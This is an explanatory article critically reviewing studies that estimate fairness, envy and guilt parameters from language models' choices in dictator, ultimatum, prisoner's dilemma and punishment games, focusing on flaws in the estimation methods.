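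The evidence of punishment is weaker, since GPT-4 made nearly the same choices after kind and unkind moves. The last two columns never differ by more than two runs out of 15. GPT-4 seems to have been less generous after any first move, kind or unkind. Leng and Yuan suspect that GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about other players' intentions, which would explain this pattern.

GPT-4 also never paid to punish when Leng and Yuan did not mention groups. In four of the games, the other player had turned down 750 for each of them, and GPT-4 could give up between 50 and 200 of its own 200 units to cut that player's payoff from 800 to nothing. It declined even when the cost was only 50.

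GPT-4 chose differently when Leng and Yuan told it that the other player belonged to a different group. It still never punished at a cost of 200, but it punished in 60 percent of runs at a cost of 150, 47 percent at 100 and 67 percent at 50. The fitted weights also vary with group membership. The human values come from a 2009 experiment by Chen and Li.

| Other player | ρ, GPT-4 | ρ, people | σ, GPT-4 | σ, people |
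|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 0.370 | 0.427 | −0.077 | −0.049 |
| Same group | 0.601 | 0.474 | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| Different group | 0.327 | 0.323 | −0.218 | −0.112 |

Both GPT-4 and people put more weight on the payoffs of members of their own group. GPT-4's ρ, the weight it puts on the other player's payoff when it is ahead, is 0.27 higher when the other player is in the same group than when they are in a different one. The difference for people is 0.15. The individual values come from the same kind of pooled fit as before, so they are less reliable than the direction of the change.

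### Cooperation in a sequential prisoner's dilemma

The second player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma knows the first player's move and doesn't have to guess it, so ρ and σ can describe the second player's choices. The payoffs from Mei and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this.

If the first player has cooperated, the second can cooperate, which gives each player 400, or defect and get 700 while the first gets nothing. Defecting scores 700 − 700ρ, so the second player cooperates if ρ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the first player has defected, the second can defect, which gives each player 300, or cooperate and get nothing while the first gets 700. Cooperating then scores 700σ, so the second player cooperates only if σ is above 3/7.

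The second of these choices separates a preference for efficiency from a preference for equality, because cooperating with a defector raises the total payoff from 600 to 700 but gives all of it to one player. In the first, mutual cooperation has both the larger total and equal payoffs, so choosing it doesn't show which of the two a player prefers.

In *Decoding GPT's hidden 'rationality' of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a game of this kind. *GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision making situations*, from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, reports the second player's cooperation rates.

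| Second player | First player cooperated | First player defected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% |

Both models differ most from people in the last column, where they cooperated with defectors more than four times as often as people did. GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more with defectors than with cooperators. This looks very different from Leng and Yuan's GPT-4, which usually kept as much as it could after another player's first move.

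Bauer and colleagues compared two explanations of these choices. Pure self-interest could explain the behaviour of 26 percent of people but at most 2.5 percent of GPT-4's decisions and 0.5 percent of GPT-3.5's. The other explanation, which they call conditional welfare, is that players care about fairness and efficiency as long as they don't end up worse off than the other player. It could explain 97 percent of the observations for GPT-4 and 84 percent for GPT-3.5.

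These shares count the choices that some allowed set of weights could produce, which is a weaker result than an estimate of the weights. A formula with adjustable weights can fit more patterns of behaviour than self-interest can, so it would explain more choices even if it were no closer to the truth. If the condition about not ending up worse off were strict, nobody would cooperate with a defector. To explain 97 percent of GPT-4's observations, the formula must allow a positive weight on the other player's payoff even when GPT-4 is behind.

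The 2023 paper describes GPT as "hyper-rationally" maximising social welfare while striving for self-preservation. Bauer, in *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research*, explains that self-preservation here means GPT cares more about its own payoff than the human's. It does not mean that the model is trying to keep itself running. Greater concern for one's own payoff is an ordinary feature of the Charness-Rabin formula, and people show it too.

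Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025) drop this language in a later version of the paper, *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, and use a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. They again find that GPT cooperates more than people do and makes choices that fit a model of fairness and efficiency. They conclude that GPT's preferences resemble human ones but its behaviour does not, so it may be a poor substitute for human subjects.

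Part of that difference in behaviour may come from beliefs about the other player. The researchers also asked GPT how likely a person was to cooperate after each move GPT could make as the first player. GPT greatly overestimated cooperation in both versions of the study. A first player who expects cooperation in return may cooperate out of self-interest, so first moves alone are weak evidence of altruism.

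With the illustrative payoffs and the human rates in the table, a first player earns 188 on average by cooperating and 364 by defecting. A self-interested first player would cooperate only if they believed that at least 91 percent of people return cooperation, but only 47 percent do. Optimism about the other player can't explain the models' choices as second players, however, because they already knew what the first player had chosen.

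### Efficiency against equality

The three sets of experiments show that most of these models are not purely selfish, though Llama 3 70B may be an exception. The results differ on whether the models prefer efficiency or equality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned toward efficiency in Horton and colleagues' games. GPT-4 chose equality in Leng and Yuan's version of Barc2, but chose efficiency when doing so didn't reduce its own payoff. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often cooperated with defectors, which suggests a preference for efficiency if cooperating gave the larger total payoff in that game, as it does in the illustration.

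The studies used different models and different prompts. Leng and Yuan asked for step-by-step reasoning, which could push a model toward the option that is easiest to justify. Mei and colleagues found that asking for an explanation raised the amount GPT-3.5 gave as dictator but did not change the amount GPT-4 gave. Running Barc2 and Berk29 on one model, with and without the request for reasoning, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompt.

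There seems to be no published Charness-Rabin fit for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates an altruism weight and an inequality weight separately for each model and persona. Its choices include splits on both sides of equality, which are needed to separate the two weights. It also estimates precision and a lapse rate, the share of choices made without regard to the payoffs, so that occasional careless answers don't distort the weights.

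*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fits a single weight on a partner's interests to decisions that two players make together under risk. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B with personas that set its attitude to risk. The model was twice as likely as people to have a weight of zero or less. But its average ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which two personas the researchers paired, a much wider range than the gap between the model and people.

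## Envy and guilt estimated from ultimatum games

A responder who rejects an ultimatum offer gives up money to stop someone else from getting more, so economists often use rejections to measure envy. Two studies fitted the Fehr-Schmidt model to chat models' ultimatum choices, and both report less envy and more guilt than in people. The envy result has some support, but the guilt result depends on a formula that assigns less guilt to proposers who offer more.

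### From the lowest acceptable offer to envy

Let the whole pot be 1 and the responder's share be s. If s is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting then has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting has a utility of 0. At the lowest share the responder will accept, the two are equal, which gives:

α = s / (1 − 2s)

For a responder who accepts a third of the pot but nothing less, both s and 1 − 2s are one third, so α is 1. When s is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1 and α is almost equal to s. A responder who accepts anything above 1 percent of the pot has an α of about 0.01.

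α rises very quickly as the threshold approaches 50 percent. It is 2 for a threshold of 40 percent, 4.5 for 45 percent and 24.5 for 49 percent, so a few strict responders can dominate an average. The method also can't detect negative envy, because a responder who accepts every offer may have an α of zero or may be glad that the other player is better off.

Experiments usually allow only offers in whole units of money, which makes the estimates somewhat uncertain. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in the working-paper version of *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had people respond to every whole-pound offer from a £20 pot. They used £5.50 as the indifference point for someone who rejected £5 and accepted £6, although the true point could be anywhere between the two. They set α to 4.5 for anyone who insisted on at least half.

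### Why offers are a poor measure of guilt

A proposer may offer half out of guilt about being ahead or out of fear that the responder will reject less. Suppose a proposer with $10 is choosing between offering $5 and offering $4. If the responder accepts $4, the proposer keeps $6 and is $2 ahead, which has a utility of 6 − 2β, where β measures guilt. A proposer with no guilt who thinks $4 has an 80 percent chance of being accepted expects a utility of 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, from offering it. That is less than the certain 5 from offering half, so this proposer offers $5. A proposer with a β of 0.4 who is 99 percent sure that $4 will be accepted expects 0.99 × 5.2, or about 5.15, and so offers $4 despite feeling more guilt.

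This problem was severe in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, where so many subjects rejected low offers that even a completely selfish proposer would have done best by offering half. The offers therefore couldn't show who felt guilty, so Blanco and colleagues measured guilt with a modified dictator game instead. Of the 33 people whose β was above 0.5 in that game, 18 offered half in the ultimatum game, compared with 11 of the 26 with a lower β. The difference was not statistically significant. People's offers were more closely related to their own rejection thresholds than to β, perhaps because they expected others to respond as they would.

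In the modified dictator game, the dictator chooses between keeping all £20 and an equal split that pays each player a smaller amount. Keeping everything has a utility of 20 − 20β, so a dictator who is indifferent between that and £12 each has a β of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. A dictator who would accept as little as £5 each has a β of 0.75. A lower amount means more guilt because the dictator is giving up more money for equality.

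### Six models from 2023 and 2024

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral 7B. Each model played both roles, with pots of $2 to $10 and whole-dollar offers. They ran each setting 100 times at a temperature of 1. They give the number of settings as both 56 and 10, but 10 is probably correct, since they also used 56 settings in a separate gambling game.

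Models first had to pass a competence test by working out how much each player would receive from an offer. A model passed if more than 80 percent of its answers were valid. Mistral 7B and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 failed, leaving six models.

Ross and colleagues estimated α (envy) by applying the threshold formula to the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time. They estimated β (guilt) as one minus the average share offered. They recalculated both parameters 50 times from random samples of ten answers per setting. They compared the estimates with Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, whose means are 0.85 for α and 0.32 for β.

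Five of the six models showed less envy than people. The sixth, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer and therefore got an extremely large α. Envy can't explain rejecting every offer, because a Fehr-Schmidt responder accepts an equal split however large its α. Ross and colleagues also report more guilt in the models than in people. The table shows the average offers and the β that their formula gives for each, with Blanco and colleagues' human proposers for comparison.

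| Proposer | Average offer | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| People | 40% | 0.60 |

The formula ranks the proposers backwards, giving a lower β to those who offer more. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the largest offers and gets the lowest β, while a proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1. Ross and colleagues cite Blanco and colleagues for the method, but the original formula used the equal payoff at which a dictator is indifferent. Ross and colleagues replaced that payoff with the ultimatum offer, which measures something else.

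The chat models' β values exceed the human figure of 0.32 only because that figure comes from a different method. If the same formula were used for everyone, people would show more guilt than all six models. The models' offers themselves, however, were higher than people's typically are. Some offers were too generous for the Fehr-Schmidt model to explain, since a proposer with any envy would never offer more than half. Blanco and colleagues excluded two people from part of their analysis for that reason.

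For a given pot, the standard deviation of offers was 21 percent of the pot for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for each version of GPT-4. Changing the answer format significantly altered only GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers.

### Gemma and the problem of small pots

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google. The pots ranged from 2 to 10 units, offers were whole numbers, and they ran each setting 100 times at a temperature of 1. Gemma accepted nearly every positive offer. The fitted α was about 0.454 and β about 0.542.

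An α of 0.454 doesn't fit a responder who accepts nearly everything. It implies that Gemma would reject offers below about 24 percent, including 1 or 2 units out of 10. The small pots probably explain the discrepancy. The smallest positive offer is an equal split in a pot of 2 and a third of the money in a pot of 3, where accepting it shows only that α is no higher than 1.

The table shows the α assigned to a purely selfish responder who rejects zero, which costs nothing, and accepts 1 unit. The last column uses Blanco and colleagues' midpoint, which here is half a unit.

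| Pot | Smallest positive offer | α from that offer | α from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | undefined | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

This responder's true α is zero, but the average estimate over pots of 3 to 10 is 0.34 without the midpoint correction. More than half of Gemma's apparent envy could come from the size of the units. Even the largest pot can't distinguish an α of zero from one of 0.12. Ross and colleagues used the same pots without the correction, so their estimates of envy are probably too high as well. That strengthens their finding that most of the models had less envy than people. Pots of 100 units would largely solve the problem.

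The β of 0.542 appears to come from the same formula as in the earlier study, since it corresponds to an average offer of 46 percent. Corazzini and colleagues also ran versions in which Gemma played as a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, and the average offers were between 46 and 48 percent. They interpret the female proposers' slightly higher β as greater concern for others, but if they used that formula, a higher β means the female proposers offered slightly less.

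### Guilt above envy

Corazzini and colleagues emphasise that Gemma's β is higher than its α, whereas people usually have a higher α. They take this to mean that the model gives more weight to avoiding an unfair advantage than to rejecting an unfair offer. Ross and colleagues also find a higher β than α for most of the models they tested.

The method easily produces estimates of guilt (β) that exceed those of envy (α). A proposer who offers half gets a β of 0.5, and α exceeds 0.5 only if the same player rejects a quarter of the pot. Any player who splits evenly and accepts a quarter will therefore appear to have more guilt than envy. Many people would also show this reversed order, because the formula gives a β of 0.60 for the average human offer, and Fehr and Schmidt assigned an α of only 0 or 0.5 to 60 percent of people.

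Human envy also exceeds human guilt less often than the comparison suggests. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 23 of 61 people had more guilt than envy, and guilt was also higher in most of the paired estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. They trace these cases to studies that used individual choices instead of strategic games. In strategic games, human envy is well above human guilt, so a model with very low envy would still be unusual. To find out whether its guilt is higher, researchers need choices that nobody can reject, such as those in dictator games.

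Such results can be read as more or less inequity aversion overall, depending on which parameter gets more attention. *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings* (Ross, 2024), an MIT thesis, describes the models as more averse to inequity than people, while the later paper reports weaker envy and stronger guilt separately.

### Why models accept low offers

The low envy estimate is better supported than the high guilt estimate because it comes directly from the offers the models accepted. It also agrees with later results, such as GPT-4o accepting $1 out of $100 in every run. But the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that some newer models accept minimal amounts, while others reject low offers as people do.

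Ross and colleagues describe accepting low offers as more economically rational. A payoff maximiser would accept them, but so would a player who wants the largest total, because a rejection destroys the whole pot. A player who cares about equality only when ahead would also accept them, so acceptances alone aren't enough to distinguish these three types of player.

Other choices give some evidence about the models' motives. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average offer of 62 percent is hard to reconcile with maximising its own payoff, even allowing for the risk of rejection. Gemma's threshold of about 1 unit implies that it usually rejected offers of zero. A player maximising only the total payoff would have accepted them, because accepting gave the proposer the whole pot and left the responder no worse off.

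The prompt may also have encouraged acceptance. Ross and colleagues told the responder to calculate both players' payoffs before deciding, which highlights that a small amount is more than nothing. Textbook accounts of the game routinely make this argument, so a model could repeat it without valuing the money.

Chat models may also accept unfair offers because their training rewards them for being agreeable, though there is little direct evidence for this. If so, the habit can be overridden. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most of the tested models reject unfair offers more often, as it does in people. This effect may reflect descriptions of human experiments in the training data.

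The public doesn't seem to require such deference either. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about models acting on someone's behalf. Respondents judged a rejection by a machine no less socially appropriate than the same rejection by a human.

### Punishing unfairness to others

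Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Outraged AI* that the chat models they tested were harsh rather than lenient when someone else was the victim of an unfair split. This suggests that a general reluctance to punish does not explain why chat models accept low offers. The study compared GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults in a third-party punishment game, where an observer can pay to punish an unfair split between two other players.

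One player divides 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer has 10 points and can pay a set cost of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gets no compensation. Everyone made 60 decisions, one for each combination of six splits and ten costs. Liu and colleagues ran 1,017 copies of each model, each with a persona prompt giving the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human subjects.

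All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30 percent of the time, for example, odds 12 times higher would mean punishing about 84 percent of the time. (Liu and colleagues print 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but their coefficient of 18.33 implies tens of millions, which suggests that it punished almost every unfair split.)

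People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost rose. The models punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, but about equally at more unequal splits. They were also less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in this respect.

Fehr-Schmidt envy can't explain this pattern. With three players, the formula averages the observer's gaps with the other two. An observer with 10 points is behind both players, even after a 15–15 split. Punishing that split for free would remove 2.5α of envy and add 5β of guilt, so an observer who declines has an α of at most 2β. After a 16–14 split, free punishment would remove 3α of envy and add 5β of guilt, for a net gain to this observer of at most β. Since β is below 1, the observer would not pay one point to punish. The models mostly left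 equal splits alone but often paid much more than that to punish unequal ones. They seem to have followed a rule that any unfair split deserves punishment, whatever their own position.

How much the models differ from people is less certain, because Liu and colleagues asked for emotional ratings before each decision. In a follow-up experiment, these questions increased punishment in people and increased it more in every model except o3-mini. For GPT-3.5, the extra increase was larger than the difference between its punishment and people's in the main experiment, so without the questions it might not have punished more than people. Punishing also cost the models no real money, while human subjects gave up points that were worth money, though only 0.01 yuan each.

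Given these results, a general reluctance to punish is unlikely to explain low envy. The models may instead tolerate unfairness to themselves while objecting to unfairness to others. GPT-4's choices also fit this pattern in Leng and Yuan's games, where it never paid to punish a player who had treated it badly unless the prompt mentioned groups. But the studies used mostly different models and very different prompts. A better test would show one model the same low offer twice, once made to itself and once to a stranger, and charge it the same amount to object each time.

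## Inequity aversion of open-weight models in dictator games

The recipient in a dictator game cannot reject the offer, so a gift there should be better evidence of guilt than an offer in the ultimatum game. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, fits the Fehr-Schmidt model to dictator choices by open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. It concludes that most of these models are more averse to inequality than people are. Many of the models did split the money evenly, but the size of the fitted parameters depends on how the method treats noise, and some of the splits look like answers to a different game.

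### Ten models and three ways of asking

The ten models include three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2 and two Llama 4 models from Meta. Most are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion and Llama 4 Maverick about 400 billion.

The prompt describes a pot of money, and the model, as dictator, chooses what share to offer another player. That player can accept or reject the offer, but the dictator keeps the whole pot if the player rejects it. A dictator who cares only about money therefore offers nothing.

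Cook and colleagues worded the game in three ways. In the first-person version, the user is the recipient and the pot "must be divided between us". In the third-person version, the model is Player A in a "bargaining game" with Player B. In the adviser version, the model helps Player A, and the prompt adds that Player A wants the highest possible number of points.

Each model answered 120 prompts. The table shows the average gift as a percentage of the pot, calculated from the published regressions for prompts that did not ask for an explanation. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

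| Model | Adviser | Player A | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |

As Player A, eight of the ten models gave between 44 and 54 percent of the endowment, compared with about 28 percent for the average person. When the game was framed in the first person, only four gave that much.

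Cook and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them favour answers that sound fair. If pleasing the user were the main reason for the gifts, models should give more when the user is the recipient. Maverick gave the user 18 points more than it gave Player B, but the two Mistral Small models gave the user 22 and 28 points less.

### What an equal split says about guilt

Suppose the pot is 1 and the dictator gives away a share p. Up to an equal split, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2p, so the Fehr-Schmidt utility is:

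U = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)·p

As in the ten-dollar example, giving raises utility only if β (guilt) is above one half. An equal split therefore shows only that β is at least one half, so β could be 0.51 or 5.

Giving nothing is equally uninformative about β. Gemma 3 gave nothing every time, which fits any β below one half, including 0.45, a value well above the human average. Cook and colleagues could not estimate Gemma 3's parameters because its answers never varied, though they infer that its inequality aversion is low.

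The choices provide even less information about α (envy), which matters only for gifts of more than half. Beyond an equal split, each additional unit given lowers utility by 1 + 2α.

### How noise produces point estimates

Cook and colleagues get point estimates from the models' departures from the best split. They use a random-utility model that limits offers to steps of ten percent and makes an offer more likely the higher its utility:

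probability of offering p = exp(U(p)/λ) / sum of exp(U(q)/λ) over all possible offers q

The noise parameter λ is the inverse of the precision γ. A model that often gives 40 percent and sometimes 30 must have a weaker preference for equality, relative to its noise, than one that almost never gives anything but half. Similarly, how often a model gives more than half is evidence about its envy.

However, the probabilities depend on only two numbers:

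- (2β − 1)/λ, which measures how steeply utility rises up to an equal split
- (1 + 2α)/λ, which measures how steeply it falls beyond one

Two numbers cannot determine the three parameters λ, α and β, because larger values of α and β can offset a larger λ and leave the choices exactly the same. The published values for Phi 4 imply that the two numbers are about 6.3 and 14.8. All four rows below match these numbers, so they fit Phi 4's answers equally well.

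| Noise, λ | Guilt, β | Envy, α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 0.31 (published) | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| 0.50 | 2.07 | 3.21 |

Nothing in the published equations favours the third row. Cook and colleagues may have used a restriction they do not describe, or the search for the best-fitting parameters may have stopped near its starting values. The standard errors are mostly small, but they come from refitting the model to resampled data, which would not reveal an early stop if every search began at the same point.

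The paper uses α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind, the reverse of the usual notation, and prints the estimates as logarithms. The next table gives them as ordinary numbers with the usual labels. Its last column gives the values of β that fit equally well if α (envy) isn't negative.

| Model | Guilt, β | Envy, α | β with the same fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 or less |
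| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 or more |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 or more |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 or more |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 or more |

OLMo 2 has the highest minimum because its fitted values imply that it more often gave too much than too little. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can fit this pattern only with very strong guilt or with negative envy, a preference for the other player to be better off. Negative envy seems the more natural reading.

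Eight of the nine published values of β are above 1. A model with such a value would throw away its own money just to narrow its lead. But the dictator game has no option to destroy money, so these values do not describe anything the models did.

In this game, giving a dollar always costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the data cannot separate the dictator's interest in money from its dislike of the gap. Adding a second price of giving would solve this problem. Phi 4 would pay up to about $2.50 to give the other player a dollar if its β were 0.71, but would pay any price if its β were 1.48. Testing whether it gives at $4 per dollar would distinguish between the two values.

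The shape of the noise also matters. The formula allows only one peak in the offers, at either nothing or half, but several models had peaks at both. It also assumes that the other offers available do not affect the odds of choosing one offer over another. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on a portfolio task and found violations of this assumption.

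It is also unclear which prompts the estimates apply to. The parameters for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average gift of 43 percent, close to what the model gave as Player A. Those for Maverick imply 21 percent, close to its first-person gift but far from the 2 percent it gave as Player A.

Cook and colleagues argue that the Fehr-Schmidt model explains the choices well because λ is small. But many values of λ fit the choices equally well, and even at the published value the formula predicts that Phi 4 will split evenly only 42 percent of the time. They also acknowledge that the Fehr-Schmidt model can rationalise almost any behaviour in this game.

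### Comparison with people and with earlier models

The human values come from Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), an earlier version of the meta-analysis of human experiments. Its averages are 0.425 for envy and 0.291 for guilt, and none of its 85 guilt estimates is above 0.80.

Cook and colleagues seem to have mixed up the human values, which they print as logarithms, −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β. The logarithm of human envy is −0.86, but they print it beside the models' guilt. The other value, −0.71, corresponds to 0.49, which matches neither average. The correct logarithm for human guilt is −1.23, so the mistake makes the gap in guilt look smaller than their own estimates imply.

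Their claim about guilt is still partly supported despite the identification problem. The models other than Maverick and Gemma 3 have a fitted β above 0.5 whatever the noise, compared with a human average of about 0.3. The claim about envy is not supported, because an α of zero fits most of the models just as well as the published value.

Even the comparison of guilt mixes two methods. Most human estimates come from experiments designed to separate α from β, and applying the Federal Reserve formula to people could give quite different results. Suppose a group of people gives a quarter of the pot on average and nobody gives more than half. Choosing at random among gifts from nothing to half would produce the same average, so the formula would set β at one half. The models' β would still be higher than the group's, but the gap would be smaller than in the current comparison.

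Cook and colleagues also report stronger inequality aversion than Ross and colleagues found in ultimatum games, although their models did not give larger shares. Ross and colleagues' six models offered between 46 and 62 percent, while the eight sharing models in Cook and colleagues' study gave between 44 and 54 percent as Player A. The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the possibility of rejection could have raised the ultimatum offers.

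The estimators probably account for most of the difference. Ross and colleagues' formula sets β at 0.5 for a model that always gives half. The Federal Reserve formula has no finite estimate for that model, because the fit keeps improving as β rises relative to the noise. Phi 4 gave between 45 and 54 percent when it played the game itself. Ross and colleagues' formula would set its β at about 0.5, a third of the published 1.48.

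The envy estimates are even less comparable, because Cook and colleagues had no responders and inferred envy from how rarely dictators gave away more than half. The two studies also had no model versions in common. Their results therefore cannot show that newer models are more averse to inequality than older ones.

### Personas and steering vectors

Personas had little effect on most models' gifts. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from an NVIDIA dataset, each with an age, occupation, city and short biography, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. Differences between personas explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts but less than 6 percent for each of the other six models in the main comparison.

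Gemma 3's response depended partly on where the persona appeared. Moving the persona from the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, to the user's message changed the model's average gift by about 19 percentage points.

These personas described ordinary people and did not tell the model how much to care about fairness, so the weak results leave open whether the models would follow direct instructions about values. Such instructions had a large effect in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

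Steering vectors had a more consistent effect. Cook and colleagues gave each model pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". They recorded the difference in the model's activations, then added multiples of that difference to the activations while the model played the dictator game. Models gave closer to nothing when steered toward optimising and closer to half when steered toward fairness. Even Gemma 3 began to share, though only at extreme settings. Cook and colleagues show these shifts in graphs but do not report average effects.

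### Answers that belong to the ultimatum game

When Cook and colleagues asked the models for explanations, the answers often cited fairness or the experimental literature. Phi 4's explanation for giving 40 percent was that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in the dictator game, having a gift accepted only costs the dictator money.

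Gemma 3 made the same mistake with a tiny, selfish offer. It described the offer as a bet that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing", although it would have done at least as well after a refusal. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, correctly stated that it would keep the pot if the other player rejected the offer. It still offered 45 percent, partly to give both sides an incentive to accept.

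The prompt makes this confusion more likely by mentioning offers, acceptance and rejection, none of which an ordinary dictator game needs. Other models may also treat the two games alike. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that only five of ten leading models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

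The adviser prompts help to show which gifts may not reflect guilt. An adviser told that Player A wants the most points should recommend giving nothing, but OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving about half, close to what they gave as dictators. They may have given weight to Player B's payoff despite the instruction, but it seems at least as likely that they misread the game, so an equal split by these three models is weak evidence of guilt.

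As advisers, Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended giving between 1 and 6 percent, so they could evidently find the profitable answer, but as Player A they gave about half. This is the best evidence in the study that a model gave up money it could work out how to keep, though the adviser prompt also included a goal that the Player A prompt did not.

Cook and colleagues ran a control called the pie game, in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which share to take. A selfish player should divide the pot evenly, and all eight models they tested came close to doing so. But a model that answered "half" to any question about dividing money would also pass.

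Even when a model understands the rules, its gifts may reflect recall of its training data. If that data includes descriptions of many people sharing in the dictator game, the model could reproduce this behaviour without any general tendency to share. Ross and colleagues changed the prompts but still could not rule out that their models had memorised the original studies.

### Disguising the game

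To make recall less likely, Cook and colleagues presented the same payoffs in different situations. In one, the user has brought yen back from Japan and can exchange them for their full value at a currency service. An acquaintance wants to buy them, and the user asks what discount to offer. A 20 percent discount transfers 20 percent of the money from the user to the buyer, just as a 20 percent gift does in the dictator game. If the buyer refuses, the user still gets the full value.

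In that version the model gives advice, so the adviser prompt is the best comparison. There was also a first-person version. The table shows the average gift or discount in percent when the model was, again, not asked for an explanation.

| Model | Advice, plain game | Advice, currency | First person, plain game | First person, currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
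| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 16 | 36 | 31 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 13 | 34 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disguise lowered gifts by 5 to 36 points in seven of the eight comparisons where the undisguised gift was above zero. Gifts from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the currency versions. Based on the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly by steering the models away from the academic literature.

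These results show that the models' gifts depend on more than the payoffs. They do not show that the models recalled their answers to the plain game, because the disguise also changes what counts as fair. A pot that "must be divided" belongs to neither player, while the yen belong to the traveller, who can fairly charge the market price. Someone who cares about fairness might split the pot and still sell the yen at full value. Testing people with the same currency prompts would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

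Social distance is another possible explanation, since people usually give less to strangers than to people they know. Cook and colleagues tested this by making the buyer either an acquaintance or a best friend. The discount changed by about two points at most, and no model was significantly more generous to the friend.

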